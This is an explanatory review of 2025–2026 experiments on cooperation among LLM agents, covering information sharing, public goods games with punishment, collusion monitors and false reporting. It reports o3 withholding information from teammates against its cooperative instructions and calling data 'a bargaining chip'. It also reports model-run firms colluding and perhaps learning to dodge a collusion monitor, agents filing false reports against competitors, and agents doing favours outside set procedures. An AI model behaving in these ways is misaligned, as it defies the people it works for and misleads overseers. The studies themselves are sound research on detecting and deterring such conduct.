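Each team consisted of ten copies of one model, which worked together for 20 rounds. The agents started with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always had two tasks, and every task required four particular pieces. In its turn, an agent could ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it liked. A sender kept its own copy, so it lost nothing by sharing. A finished task earned $10,000 of simulated revenue for the agent that submitted it, but all ten had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

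The best policy is to ask for everything missing, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks, which Yadav and colleagues treat as the attainable output. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17% of that, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. With 30 rounds instead of 20, o3 reached only about 25%.

Stronger models were not generally worse. Across the eight models tested, output had almost no correlation with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, but only a strong relationship would show up in so small a sample.

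### Unwilling or unable?

A team may do badly because its agents refuse to share or because they are bad at the work. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent all the necessary requests, and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask for what they needed. The agents submitted their own tasks in both versions.

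| Share of attainable output | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

When replies were automated, o3 reached 95%, so it knew how to ask for information and submit tasks. It reached only 15% when requests were automated, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that it was unwilling to share. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was poor at asking.

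Refusals may not explain the whole shortfall, because dealing with other agents' requests seems to have disrupted the rest of o3's work. When requests were automated, o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it held all four pieces. When replies were automated, it submitted all such tasks.

Automating o3-mini's requests cut its output from 50% to 17%. The drop is surprising because o3-mini had answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary runs, so ensuring that every request was sent should have helped. The software contacted the listed holders of every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have received more requests than it could handle.

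Even partial refusal can make success much less likely when a task needs several contributions. o3 answered 62% of the automated requests. If four requests each have an independent 62% chance of success, all four succeed only 15% of the time. This matches o3's actual output partly by luck, since agents could ask again in the next round.

### What the agents wrote

The agents also had to write a private explanation of their strategy each turn. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these explanations for phrases about withholding, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39% of o3's explanations, 8% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the experiment had no market and bargaining only slowed the group down.

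Yadav and colleagues caution that a model's explanation may rationalise its choice rather than cause it. The explanations fit o3's behaviour but not o3-mini's, since only 0.1% of o3-mini's contained such phrases. Overload is therefore a more likely cause of o3-mini's poor result, though the model could also have held back without writing about it.

### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes separately. In the first, they paid the sender a bonus of $1,000, or 10% of a task's value, for each piece it shared. In the second, they spelled out the best policy in the instructions. In the third, they hid the agents' earnings from one another, along with public system messages and each agent's record of its own past thoughts.

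| Tasks completed | No change | Bonus | Explicit policy | Less visible information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 100 | 63 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 137 | 157 | 117 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 123 | 129 | 133 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 126 | 140 | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 163 | 165 | 162 |

The bonus raised o3's output by 191%. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 5%, well within the variation between runs. The 10% bonus is larger than it sounds, because a task that needs four pieces from other agents generates $4,000 in bonuses.

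The bonus also raised the proportion of ready tasks that o3 submitted from 45% to 77%, while the proportion of requests it answered rose only from 60% to 69%. The explicit policy raised o3's output by 83% without any payment, even though o3 answered slightly fewer requests than before. The bonus may therefore have worked partly by making clear what the agents should do.

### Newer models

All eight models date from 2025, and today's best are far more capable. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested some slightly newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in games where a player gives up points by cooperating. These models nearly always made the selfish choice. But they were instructed to maximise their own points, so the result doesn't show that they would withhold from a group they had been told to help.

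Small open models can also withhold while working on a shared problem. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) found that rewarding useful information during training reduced several kinds of coordination failure but left withholding almost unchanged, at 18.5% of conversations before and 18.7% after. This doesn't conflict with the o3 result, because the bonus that helped o3 was offered while the agents worked rather than during training.

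Agents can also help each other too much. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents that did each other favours outside the procedures they were supposed to follow. Telling the agents to change only what their own task required stopped the favours without reducing their success. A pool that shares dangerous findings would need agents that refuse some requests, so a high rate of sharing isn't always good.

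### Agents that can punish each other

Experiments on punishment mostly use public goods games, in which contributing lowers the contributor's own payoff. They test free-riding more than withholding, but they show how agents use a penalty.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. When all seven were in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed, although the group gained overall.

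Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group could spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

| | Tokens contributed, out of 20 | Share contributing 5 or fewer | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
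|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the older, non-reasoning models and free-rode much more. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, unlike people, who mostly punished. GPT-4o never punished anyone and still had no free-riders, so punishment can't explain its cooperation.

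Punishment also reduced total earnings, because an agent had to give up one token to destroy three of the target's. At high effort, o3-mini punished the most relative to its rewards and earned 37.0 a round. Its agents would have earned 40 if they had all contributed nothing and left each other alone. The 37.0 figure comes from a single run, as does the one for o1-preview, and all these models are now old.

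Two follow-ups from 2026 found that the option to punish can make matters worse. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested groups of four agents, using open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The option lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible, by up to 53% of what each agent could give. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Punishment may have driven contributions down, or agents may have punished more as contributions fell.

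*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish lowered the models' final contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas it raises people's by about 12. Some models punished high contributors more than low ones, which would discourage contributing.

These results may not hold for stronger models. They can also depend on trivial details. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, reversing the order in which the two actions were listed lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of letting agents in a pool fine each other at will.

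### Penalties from a central authority

Agents seem to prefer a central enforcer. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed what rules to adopt. In 30 runs, they never proposed that members pay to punish each other, only penalties that an administrator would impose.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested penalties of this kind in a simulated market where two firms, each run by a model, decided how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each leaving one product largely to the other. Power companies also withhold by cutting output to raise prices, so this test is closer to the electricity cases than a public goods game is.

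A program monitored the market for signs of collusion. It warned a firm first, then fined it and finally suspended it, but firms that changed their behaviour could return to good standing. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without the program and 5.6% with it. A written ban with no penalty did not reliably reduce collusion. The program based its fines on much the same market patterns that the study used to measure collusion, so the firms may partly have learned to avoid those patterns.

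*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) reports that penalties also reduce collusion among simpler pricing programs, which learn from rewards over many rounds, and that this collusion falls towards zero as the penalty grows. But *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested newer language models, including GPT-6-Luna, and found that an unexplained penalty did not reliably stop two agents that were already in the habit of breaking a rule. Naming the violation clearly helped in only one of three models.

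Members can also agree on payments in advance. In one of the games that Tewolde and colleagues used, three players earn 1.5 points each if all contribute. A player that holds back while the others contribute gets 2 and leaves them with 1 each, so it gains 0.5 and the others lose 1 between them. A harm-based penalty would make that player compensate the others for their loss, leaving it with 1 point, less than it would have earned by contributing.

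The agents proposed such contracts themselves and voted on them, and the experiment enforced the payments automatically. Across four games, agents with contracts achieved 80% of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7% with no such help. Agents that were shown their partners' past behaviour achieved only 23% to 32%. That is discouraging for pools that rely on publishing members' records, although a real member may care more about its reputation than an agent playing for points.

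### False reports

An authority that can't see everything has to rely on reports from members, and members can abuse the reporting system. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated agents that competed to market products, run chatbots or catch fish. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version one report was enough to remove the target.

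Half the agents ran on a model that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on bad advice and insecure code. This training had nothing to do with reporting, but in the marketing and chatbot simulations these agents filed many false reports against competitors. The simple rule then removed honest agents nearly as fast as dishonest ones. In the fishing simulation, the reports from the agents with this training were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others reduced their catch.

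Having a small model check each report helped in all 12 settings tested. Removing anyone whose report failed the check worked very well in some settings but also punished honest mistakes, and in one it did worse than chance. The most dependable rule gave each agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + k × (1 + 2 + … + false reports)).

Reports from unreliable agents count for less, and each further false report takes more valid reports to offset. If k is 3, an agent starts at 0.67 and drops to 0.33 after one false report. It then needs six valid reports to return to 0.67, or 18 after two false reports. This rule came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. A pool that lets competitors report each other's refusals could use a similar score, as long as it can check some of the reports.

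### What a bonus shows about a penalty

A $1,000 bonus for sharing and a $1,000 fine for refusing are the same incentive to an agent that only compares payoffs, since either makes sharing $1,000 better than refusing. o3's response to the bonus therefore suggests that a small fine might also work when withholding brings no gain, but it is weak evidence about whether such a fine would deter a lab that gains a lot by delaying a competitor.

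A bonus must also be paid to members that would have shared anyway. With the bonus, the Gemini 2.5 Pro team completed about two more tasks, worth some $18,000. Its agents needed more than 400 transfers to do all their work, by a rough estimate from the task rules, so the bonuses would have come to over $400,000. When everyone shares, a pool that uses fines pays only for checking. But a wrongful fine can drive an honest member away, which is worse than wasting money on an undeserved bonus.

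Bonuses and fines also invite different kinds of cheating. A bonus encourages members to send things nobody needs, and some agents began sending information without being asked. Yadav and colleagues limited this by ignoring duplicates, which is easy when all the items are alike but hard with safety findings. A fine encourages members to hide what they have, but the agents could not do this because a public directory listed who held each piece.

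Refusals were easy to identify in the experiment because it logged every request and reply, and no agent had a good reason to refuse. Real pools lack much of the data needed to detect withholding, and their members sometimes refuse because sharing would be costly or dangerous. A penalty that worked perfectly on these agents might still fail in a real pool or punish the wrong members.

Yadav and colleagues did not test a fine. A useful next experiment would replace the bonus with a fine of $1,000 for each unanswered request and run the teams with and without the public directory. If the agents shared under the fine only when the directory was public, a penalty could not do much good until the pool had a way to find out what its members hold.
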